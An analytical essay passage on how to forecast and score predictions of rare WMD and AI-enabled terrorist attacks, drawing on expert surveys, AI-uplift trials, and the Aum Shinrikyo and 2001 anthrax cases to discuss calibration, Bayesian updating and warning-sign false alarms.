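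No such attack had happened by 2015, and the question's wording makes that hard to dispute. North Korea's nuclear explosions in 2006, 2009 and 2013 don't count because they were tests, and Lugar had asked about attacks.

The fact that an event didn't happen doesn't show that a 29 percent forecast of it was wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid. But the highest of those estimates, for a radiological attack affecting a major part of a city, averaged 27.1 percent, which left a 73 percent chance of no such attack in the five years.

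A better test is to compare the survey with a rival forecast. Suppose a sceptic had put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack at 1 percent. A decade without an attack had a 99 percent chance under his forecast and a 71 percent chance under the survey's, so it was 1.4 times as likely if he was right. Someone who thought in 2005 that the two forecasts were equally likely to be right should by 2015 have given the sceptic's a 58 percent chance and the survey's 42 percent.

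The survey's ten-year averages for three other kinds of attack were 40 percent for radiological, 32.6 percent for biological and 30.5 percent for chemical. Suppose the sceptic had said 1 percent for each of these too, and that none of the four kinds of attack happened. If the four are treated as independent, which Lugar warned they were not, the probability of no attack was 20 percent on the survey's figures and 96 percent on the sceptic's. That favours the sceptic by nearly 5 to 1.

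But in August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army. Lugar's announcement referred to a "major" chemical or biological attack, and the survey also covered governments, since it included a question on whether terrorists or a government were more likely to carry out a nuclear attack. If Ghouta counts, the survey's figures give the outcome a 9 percent chance and the sceptic's give it 1 percent, which favours the survey by 9 to 1. Whether the survey or the sceptic did better therefore depends on whether the 85 specialists had in mind events like a single attack in a civil war.

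Later writers misreported the forecasts, which made them even harder to check. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects dozens of later references to Lugar's survey. One academic paper described the figures as the chances of attacks on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world. A news headline reported a 70 percent chance of nuclear terrorism in the next decade, but 70 percent was Lugar's rough upper figure for all four kinds of attack together. A government library's blog reported that the likelihood of an attack would rise by 30 to 40 percent, mistaking a probability for an increase.

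The Wall Street Journal's Carl Bialik, whose column is in the same collection, suspected the experts of overstating the risk because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. The outcome is weak evidence for his suspicion. Showing a consistent bias would take many such surveys with unambiguous questions.

### "More likely than not"

In December 2008, a commission ordered by Congress, usually called the WMD Commission, published its report, *World at Risk*. Its central sentence, repeated in the commission's later progress report *The Clock Is Ticking*, said that terrorists were "more likely than not" to use "a weapon of mass destruction" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". In January 2010, the WMD Commission (2010) restated the forecast and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

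Whether the forecast came true depends on how one defines a weapon of mass destruction. Terrorists used no nuclear weapon in those five years, and no biological weapon that caused mass casualties. But in April 2013 a man mailed letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama and a senator. That month two brothers also attacked the Boston Marathon with pressure-cooker bombs, and prosecutors charged the survivor with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American criminal law includes ordinary bombs in the term. The commissioners clearly meant something much worse than either case, but they didn't specify how much worse in the forecast.

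The opening condition also makes the forecast hard to test, because a defender could say that the world had acted decisively if no attack happened and that it hadn't if one did. To prevent this, the commission would have needed to define decisive action in advance and, ideally, give separate probabilities with and without it. Later accounts also tended to omit the condition. *Preventing an attack* (Kramer, 2009) kept it, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted only the prediction when it criticised the report.

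A forecast that an attack within five years is "more likely than not" could mean any probability from 51 to 99 percent. Five years without an attack would favour a sceptic's 1 percent forecast over a 51 percent forecast by only about 2 to 1, but over a 90 percent forecast by about 10 to 1.

The commission's critics objected mainly that it gave no reasoning for its figure. According to the Cato Institute, the only explanation in the report, which ran to more than 100 pages, was that the commission had talked to many experts. At a counterterrorism conference described in ASIS's *Nuclear Threat* (2009), several specialists doubted that the risk was so high. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the prediction drew more attention and criticism than the 15 recommendations it was meant to support.

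The Cato Institute also pointed to the record of one commissioner, Graham Allison. In 1995 Allison wrote that, without a determined programme of action, there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out. In 2004 he called a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not, and in 2006 he repeated this, still giving a period of a decade. If the chance of an attack had been 50 percent in each of the two separate periods, 1995 to 1999 and 2004 to 2014, there would have been a 25 percent chance of no attack in either. The absence of attacks is therefore mild evidence that his estimates were too high, and it is weaker still because his forecasts were conditional. When a forecaster keeps extending the deadline, it can take decades to accumulate strong evidence against him.

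### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

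| Forecast for the year | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.3 |

Both rules reward honesty. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

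Only the first term depends on her answer, and it is smallest when p equals q. For rare events, that term is tiny even when her forecast is far off in relative terms. If the true chance is 0.1 percent and she says 1 percent, her tenfold error adds an average of only 0.000081 a year to her Brier score. When the event happens, forecasters who said 0.1 percent and 1 percent get nearly the same Brier score, but their logarithmic scores differ by 2.3 points.

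Neither rule can separate the two forecasters until an attack happens. A year without an attack is 0.999/0.99, or 1.009, times as likely if the true risk is 0.1 percent as it is at 1 percent. An analyst who trusted both forecasters equally when ChatGPT came out would, after four quiet years, put 51 percent on the lower figure. Reaching 95 percent would take about 325 quiet years. A single attack would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 250 quiet years.

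Tournaments could in principle get around this by asking very many questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on forecasts of human extinction, describes a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

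Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1 percent. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every question also concerned an event that rare, about 1,000 would be enough, and a platform could collect that many over several years. The result would still show only who is good at forecasting the kinds of rare events in the question set, and skill at forecasting election upsets or storms may not carry over to attacks.

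### Experts and superforecasters on epidemics

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk, about disasters up to 2100. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the biorisk experts gave 3 percent. For human extinction from such a pathogen, the medians were 0.01 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

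They differed much less on attacks of a size that past events can help forecast. Counting attacks by states and others together, superforecasters expected two uses of a biological weapon killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the experts expected 3.4. For uses killing 100,000 or more, the experts' median was zero and the superforecasters' figures added up to about 0.19. The experts thus gave higher odds of human extinction than the superforecasters did, but lower odds of a much smaller disaster. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to specific causes, or that the experts had causes in mind that the questions left out. Only seven biorisk experts finished the final survey, so their medians could easily have been different.

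In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how AI would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median for 2028 as 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute describes the generalists' results as similar. The experts' median was 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts complete one demanding laboratory procedure, but 0.4 percent if developers also made their models harder to trick and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders.

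Those forecasts can't be scored yet, but one of the assumptions can. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them in April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5 percent, five times the baseline, although no new incident had occurred. The institute surveyed its next panel after the result was known, and the median was still 0.3 percent, even though that panel's definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. The lower estimate may also be reasonable. If AI clears a hurdle five years early, the hurdle was probably easier than people thought, and clearing it is a weaker sign of danger. A conditional forecast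 is therefore a poor substitute for asking experts again once the condition is met.

### One trial and 65 revised forecasts

That later panel provides the best measurement so far of how forecasters respond to a single piece of evidence. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The organisers treated three of the tasks as essential. Half the novices could use only the internet, and the other half could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would finish all three essential tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

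| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected AI to help, but it made no measurable difference. The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. Even these small counts rule out the typical forecasts. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16 percent, it would have been about four in a thousand.

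Superforecasters came closest, although their advantage could be partly luck. The institute found no statistically significant difference between them and the experts, and with only one trial to predict, all the answers could be off in the same direction. Superforecasters tend to give low probabilities for unusual events, and in this trial low answers happened to be right. If AI had tripled the novices' success, the virologists might have looked more accurate.

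Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the result. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although Parry and colleagues describe most forecasters as revising slightly downwards. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

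A reduction of a third is plausible for evidence of this sort. The trial tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory skills, which is only one stage of Righetti's model. It did not test experienced biologists, and it gave no information about how many people would attempt an attack or how a pathogen would spread.

The panel's median risk estimate would be 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and 5 percent of the others did. Answers to such hypothetical questions help check a forecaster's reasoning, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she would move from 0.3 percent to 0.2 after a null result and to 0.7 after a fivefold difference, and saw no other possibilities, she must have given the fivefold difference a 20 percent chance,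 since 0.8 × 0.2 plus 0.2 × 0.7 is 0.3. Group medians don't have to obey this rule, but an analyst can apply it to herself. If she thinks bad news is quite likely and would double her estimate, while good news would hardly change it, her current estimate is too low.

The forecasters' estimates differed from one another much more than they changed in response to the trial. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter put it at 1 percent or above, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed noticeably in the second survey, after they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. Some of that narrowing came from learning from the evidence, and some may have come from people moving towards the group.

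### Proxies that resolve sooner

An analyst who can't wait 325 years has to forecast something more frequent that is closely related to the rare event. Williams proposes several such measures for biological risk, including the share of DNA suppliers that voluntarily screen their orders, the number of virology graduates and AI's progress in understanding biology. An analyst can check forecasts of these within a year or two, although none directly measures how many people want to cause harm.

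Smaller attacks are a good proxy for large ones if death tolls still follow the historical curve, on which attacks that kill ten or more people are 25 times as common as attacks that kill a hundred or more. If an analyst is choosing between rates of 0.1 and 1 percent a year for AI-assisted attacks that kill a hundred or more, the corresponding rates for attacks that kill ten or more are about 2.5 and 25 percent. About 13 years without an attack of either size would favour the lower estimate by 19 to 1. But if AI changed the ratio of large attacks to small ones, which is one of the main things people worry about, a record of few or no small attacks would be falsely reassuring.

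Tests of AI systems produce results faster still, but the results can conflict. In April 2025 o3 matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, a result the first panel had associated with a fivefold increase in risk. A few months later, the laboratory trial found that the models of that summer gave novices no benefit, and the second panel lowered its estimate. The trial is closer to the event being forecast because it measured what people did instead of what a model answered. But it is slower to repeat, and AI has advanced a great deal since summer 2025. The second panel's median forecast was that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. The first panel's five-year miss is a reason to doubt that AI will improve this slowly.

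A proxy also needs a clear rule for deciding whether it has happened. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, predicted in 2025 that an incident involving AI would be severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to meet urgently. This is easier to check than whether an attack was "major", because meetings are public. But only a meeting called in response to a specific incident fits the prediction, so the scheduled debate on AI that the Security Council had already held in September 2025 does not count. Whether the prediction comes true also depends on how diplomats react, not just on the attack.

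### Nine predictions about the first major attack

Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others tried to forecast how a major attack would happen, rather than when, in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it. The paper examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI.

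Casper discussed the work in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The team took these thresholds from some of the new laws on advanced AI. This definition is far easier to check than the wording used in 2005 and 2008. People could still dispute whether an attack met it, because investigators would have to decide which injuries were serious, what the damage cost, and whether AI enabled the attack or was merely present.

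One expectation Casper described is that the harm will come through a biological, chemical or cyber attack, the dangers that developers and government AI institutes mainly test for. This prediction can't be wrong if the nine predictions cover only those three kinds of attack, but it could easily be wrong as a forecast about terrorism in general. If ten deadly attacks a year involved AI and followed the historical curve, the chance of one killing 50 or more people would be about 8 percent a year, and most such attacks would use guns, bombs or vehicles.

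Casper also thinks a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded closed model, which people can reach only through its developer. The only other possibility is a well-safeguarded closed model, but after an attack, almost any model that had helped would look poorly safeguarded. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to rate the safeguards of each leading model now.

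Predictions of this kind describe what an attack would look like if one happened, so they don't help estimate how often attacks will happen. They also can't be scored until an attack happens, and then only once. They are mainly useful for deciding where to look beforehand. A forecaster who accepts the prediction about open-weight models should pay closer attention to plots involving those models, since a developer's logs would never reveal such plots.

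### Are such probabilities any use to governments?

The strongest case against using these numbers comes from the essay with the two imaginary forecasters, which argues that published probabilities of extinction caused by AI are too unreliable to inform policy and that their precision misleads people. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory or by showing a good track record. Extinction has no similar past events. For asteroid impacts, a theory links size to frequency, but nothing comparable exists for AI. Track records can't expose someone who overstates rare risks, as the thought experiment shows. That leaves personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the estimates of the upper-quartile AI expert and the lower-quartile superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100.

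The essay also argues that legitimacy requires a government to give people an explanation they could accept when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the release of open models, and that "a skilled forecaster said 3 percent" isn't such an explanation. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* finds similarly wide differences among published estimates of the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, after many more decades of study.

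This argument applies only partly to AI misuse. Attacks have reference classes, decades of records and a fairly stable curve of death tolls. The essay treats the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, and by that measure a bombing planned with a chatbot is much closer to a car accident than to extinction, while an epidemic that kills 100,000 is closer to extinction. The demand for an explanation can also be met. The 2008 commission gave a figure with no reasoning, whereas a staged estimate lets critics see each assumption and replace those they reject.

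An honest forecast of a rare event is usually near the higher end of the forecaster's range, which weakens the essay's argument that the logarithmic score would inflate published figures. The essay concludes that an uncertain forecaster does best to report the higher end of her range, because the score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent a year should say about 0.5 percent, the average of the two, since that is the probability of the event given what she knows. Whether this average is inflated depends on whether she had good grounds for taking the 1 percent seriously, and here the essay's concern that people worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting has some merit.

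In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2026) points out that American regulators have for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He thinks regulators should do the same for the most severe AI risks. This practice shows that insurers can price such attacks, but not that their prices are accurate, because an insurer can charge the wrong premium for a rare attack for decades without finding out.

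Analysts also can't give a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios, and estimating their probabilities in a separate step. This separation should help, because a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is, but a long list of frightening scenarios can still push estimates up. A May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center argued that expectations of AI terrorism are already based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology.

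A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide what to spend, and its decision will make sense only for some levels of risk. A paper in Baxter and colleagues' collection noted that 62 percent of Lugar's respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack between 10 and 50 percent, and that the high end would justify five times as much defensive spending as the low end. The practical test is therefore whether credible forecasts differ enough to change a particular decision.

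Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, the damage threshold in the institute's second survey. At a yearly risk of 0.005 percent, the survey's lower quartile, it would prevent an expected $25 million of damage a year. At 1 percent, the upper quartile, it would prevent $5 billion. If the safeguard cost $10 million a year, it would be worth having at either figure, despite the 200-fold difference. If it cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth having only if the risk were above 0.2 percent. The median forecast after the trial was exactly 0.2 percent, so the forecasts don't settle whether it would be worth having at that price.

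## How have intelligence analysts acted on a few early warnings?

Unlike forecasting panels, which answer predefined questions, police and intelligence analysts often start with an unexplained event, and what they expect next depends on what kind of event they think it was. In Japan in 1994, police mistook an attack by an organised group for an accident, and then for one man's crime. In the United States after 2001, many officials and analysts treated a crime probably committed by one man as the start of a campaign.

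### Matsumoto and Tokyo

On the night of 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that expected the end of the world, released the nerve agent sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city of about 200,000. Seven people died, and an eighth died of the after-effects in 2008. Ushiyama (2018), in *Latency Through Uncertainty*, reconstructed what the police and newspapers believed in the following months.

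The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kōno, who lived beside the car park where the attack began. He had made the first emergency call after his wife collapsed, and The Japan Times (2014) reports that the next call came 29 minutes later. His dogs had been poisoned too, and he kept chemicals at home. According to Asahi Shimbun, the police had concluded by 30 June that someone had made a mistake while mixing chemicals. On 4 July forensic scientists identified the gas as sarin, which nobody makes by accident. The police still suspected Kōno, but now of a deliberate attack carried out alone, although experts said that he could not have made sarin with what he had.

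The police investigating Matsumoto reasoned from the kinds of event they knew. They first considered a household accident with chemicals. For deliberate attacks, the obvious reference class was Japan's Marxist guerrillas, but they had used guns and explosives against public institutions and were in decline by the 1990s. Nobody claimed responsibility, so the police suspected a lone culprit with a local grudge. They had no reference class for a chemical attack by a religious movement, because there had never been one.

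Better evidence soon arrived, which Takashi Kakimi, then director of the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau, described in a 2025 book. The review *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* summarises the book.

| Date | What the police learned |
|---|---|
| Early August 1994 | The casualties included a judge who was hearing a civil suit concerning Aum. An Aum affiliate had bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin. |
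| About the same time | An Aum newsletter had mentioned sarin before the Matsumoto attack. |
| End of September | Fumes had killed plants near an Aum site in Yamanashi prefecture. |
| 16 November | Soil from the area contained sarin residue. |
| February 1995 | Aum members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, who died. |

Police planned to raid Aum on 22 March 1995. On 20 March, Aum members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, apparently to disrupt the investigation. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, reports 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries.

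The laboratory result came 124 days before the subway attack. By then the police had strong evidence that the group had sarin, so forecasting was no longer the problem. But making sarin was not yet a crime in itself, and the police thought a raid would endanger their officers. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, and the elite Tokyo investigators had no case to work on until the February kidnapping. "We were completely behind," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025).

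A raid in November might have prevented the attack, but it might also have provoked one earlier. Six Aum followers worked for the Tokyo police, so the group could have learned of a planned raid. Unlike the timing of an earthquake, the timing of a terrorist attack can change when someone acts on a warning.

Other agencies did no better. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) quotes a senior American law enforcement official saying of Aum, "they weren't on our radar screen". The subcommittee's staff could say only that the group "may have" tried to use a biological weapon in Tokyo. Aum had tried to commit a mass killing there with one in June 1993 and failed, but more than two years later the staff still could not confirm the attempt.

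Kobayashi (2025), in *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack*, argues that the police could collect and analyse intelligence well enough, but that their leaders never clearly told the intelligence department what they needed to know. He suggests that this view may be supported by the fact that Japan has had no comparable attack since it reformed its system. This is weak support, because such attacks were so rare before 1995 that thirty years without one would have been likely even without the reforms.

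### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters were dated 11 September 2001, the day of the attacks on the United States, and ended with Islamist slogans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know in the early years whether a foreign state, a terrorist organisation, a domestic group or an individual was responsible.

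Outside government, many people grouped the 2001 anthrax letters with the deadliest recent attacks. In *Assessing the Threat of Mass-Casualty Bioterrorism*, written around early 2003, Ackerman and Pate discussed them alongside 11 September, the Tokyo subway attack and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and warned that the country had to prepare for an escalation to mass-casualty attacks. They also saw reasons for doubt. The sender seemed to want to frighten people more than to kill many, and might have been a scientist from a state weapons programme, perhaps even the American one. Ackerman and Pate therefore included the right kind of person among the possible culprits, but they still used the letters as evidence of what terrorist groups might do next.

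Some politicians were much less careful. In January 2005 Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within ten years. The ricin letters of 2013 proved him right if a few poisoned letters count as such an attack. But he had also called the biological threat the greatest existential threat in the world, and nothing on that scale followed.

*Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) argued that people were crediting terrorists with the abilities of states. Government agencies and private institutes ran exercises in which terrorists could already spread smallpox or plague. One exercise, Dark Winter, assumed that each smallpox patient would infect ten others, about three times the historical average. Yet al-Qaeda had apparently not begun laboratory work when American forces entered Afghanistan. Leitenberg also argued that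 nobody could tell what the 2001 anthrax letters implied about international terrorists until investigators found the sender and could rule out a link to the American biodefence programme. According to the study's foreword, the federal government appropriated almost $30 billion within four years with hardly any analysis of the threat.

That spending left less money for other health threats. In the 2006 budget, the National Institutes of Health was due to receive $1.76 billion for biodefence research and to spend $120 million on influenza, which had killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) called Leitenberg's work a much-needed antidote to exaggeration. Some of the biodefence money probably also helped against natural disease, as Ackerman and Pate had hoped.

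By 2007, genetic tests had traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek charges, and the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone. He never stood trial, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. But if the department was right, the letters were very little evidence about al-Qaeda. Official warnings hardly changed. Leitenberg describes a run of reports stressing bioterrorism in autumn 2008, and the WMD Commission made its "more likely than not" forecast that December.

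The years without a larger attack should have lowered forecasts even before anyone identified Ivins. Suppose that at the end of 2001 an analyst thought the letters were equally likely to have come from a group, which would make the yearly chance of a larger attack 30 percent, or from an individual, which would make it 1 percent. Her forecast for 2002 would be 15.5 percent. After five years without a larger attack, she would put the probability of a group at 15 percent, and her forecast for the next year would be 5.4 percent. After seven, it would be 3.4 percent. New defences might partly explain why there was no larger attack, so she should lower her forecast somewhat less than this.

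Analysts can learn little from one incident about how often such incidents happen, but they can learn a lot about the person or group behind it. If the culprit is still free and able to attack again, the risk over the next few months can be many times the long-run average. If the culprit worked alone and has been caught, the risk may fall almost to its level before the incident.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

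Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which helps avoid the kind of mistake the Matsumoto police made. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help her choose between them, however striking it looks. She tries to reject explanations instead of confirming her favourite, checks whether her conclusion rests on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence, and says what future evidence would change her mind.

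An analyst who used the method on Matsumoto in August 1994 might have drawn up this table.

| Evidence | Accident | Lone resident | Guerrillas | Aum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kōno called first, and his dogs were poisoned | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The gas was sarin | Rules it out | Strongly against | Against | Fits, if Aum could make it |
| Residential target, no claim of responsibility | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |
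| A judge in an Aum case was among the casualties | Coincidence | Coincidence | Coincidence | Fits |
| An Aum affiliate had bought relevant chemicals | Coincidence | Coincidence | Coincidence | Fits |

The facts in the first row drew attention to Kōno, but they fit every column because the attackers had parked next to his house. The chemicals he kept at home also counted against him until experts said he could not have made sarin from them.

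Heuer's method doesn't produce a probability, but Bayes' rule does. Suppose the analyst had given Aum only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being responsible, and that the clues about the judge and the chemical purchase were each 20 times as likely if Aum was responsible as if it wasn't. Together the two clues would raise the probability to 29 percent. If the newsletter were also 20 times as likely, it would raise the probability to 89 percent. That is too high, because the purchase and the newsletter both indicate an interest in sarin, so the newsletter adds less once she knows about the purchase. Even so, the first two clues would have been enough for her to take seriously an explanation that had seemed unthinkable.

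The calculation works only if Aum is on the list, and nobody put it there in June. It also uses clues chosen in hindsight. In August the police had many other leads, and the newsletter had turned up in another prefecture's investigation into a missing lawyer.

The experimental evidence for the method is poor. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts recently trained in it with colleagues from the same cohort who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in its final probabilities. Simple arithmetic helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 percent. The task was artificial and supplied all the hypotheses, so the study couldn't test whether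 the method helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, as the Matsumoto police needed to do.

### Words, numbers and confidence

If the analyst had reported her 29 percent estimate to Kakimi under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American intelligence analysis, she would have had to call Aum's guilt "unlikely".

| Term in Directive 203 | Probability |
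|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, helped write a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In a 1964 essay he proposed giving such phrases fixed numerical meanings, such as about 75 percent for "probable".

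A shared scale prevents that kind of misunderstanding, but it loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into a few broad ranges like these. This made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Numbers also let an agency check how accurate its forecasts are. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 numerical forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them well calibrated, though a little too cautious. That study didn't compare numbers with words, and it provides little evidence about very rare events.

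The scale is nearly useless for rare events. Righetti's baseline of 0.15 percent a year for a deliberate epidemic is below its lowest range, and his figure for more capable AI, about 1 percent, only just reaches that range. The wording would therefore stay almost the same after a sevenfold rise in risk. Analysts should state such risks in numbers, for example as 1 in 700.

The directive also makes analysts separate probability from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The distinction matters because two people can give the same probability for different reasons. A 50 percent forecast based on one doubtful informant could change a lot tomorrow, whereas one for a coin toss will stay the same until the coin lands.

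It is hard to test whether confidence levels help, because no outcome can prove "low confidence" wrong. An analyst can make her confidence testable by saying how much a particular piece of evidence would change her estimate. In August 1994, an analyst could have put the probability that Aum was responsible at 29 percent, and added that sarin residue near one of its sites would raise it above 95 percent. Readers would then have known how uncertain she was and what to look for. The police ordered soil samples only on 7 October, after the complaint about fumes.

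### Indicators and false alarms

An indicator is an observable sign that an analyst chooses in advance because it would be more likely if a particular danger were real. Choosing early matters because almost any detail looks significant after an attack, and because it gives officials time to agree on a response. Japan's police had an excellent indicator by 16 November but no agreed plan for acting on it.

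*Anticipating Rare Events of Terrorism and WMD* (Chesser, 2008) collects proposals for finding warning signs, including statistical searches for conditions that precede attacks and automatic flags that alert military planners when an assumption is no longer true. Their usefulness would depend on how often they raised false alarms.

Suppose a warning sign catches 90 percent of real plots and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless cases. Among 100,000 cases there is one plot. The sign flags 0.9 plots on average, and it also flags 1 percent of the other 99,999 cases, or about 1,000. The chance that an alert is real is therefore

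0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,100

The general formula, with p for the share of cases that are plots, s for the share of plots caught and f for the share of harmless cases flagged, is

P(plot, given an alert) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table shows what happens when the analyst changes one thing at a time.

| Per 100,000 cases | Plots caught | False alerts | Chance an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
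| Original sign | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Catches every plot | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 1 in 110 |
| Adds an independent second sign, equally good | 0.81 | 10 | 1 in 13 |
| Looks only where one case in 1,000 is a plot | 90 | 999 | 1 in 12 |

Detecting a larger share of plots hardly changes the odds that an alert is real. Reducing false alerts improves those odds, and so does adding a second warning sign, provided that it doesn't produce false alerts in the same cases as the first. If angry language triggers both signs, for instance, a novelist writing angry dialogue will set off both.

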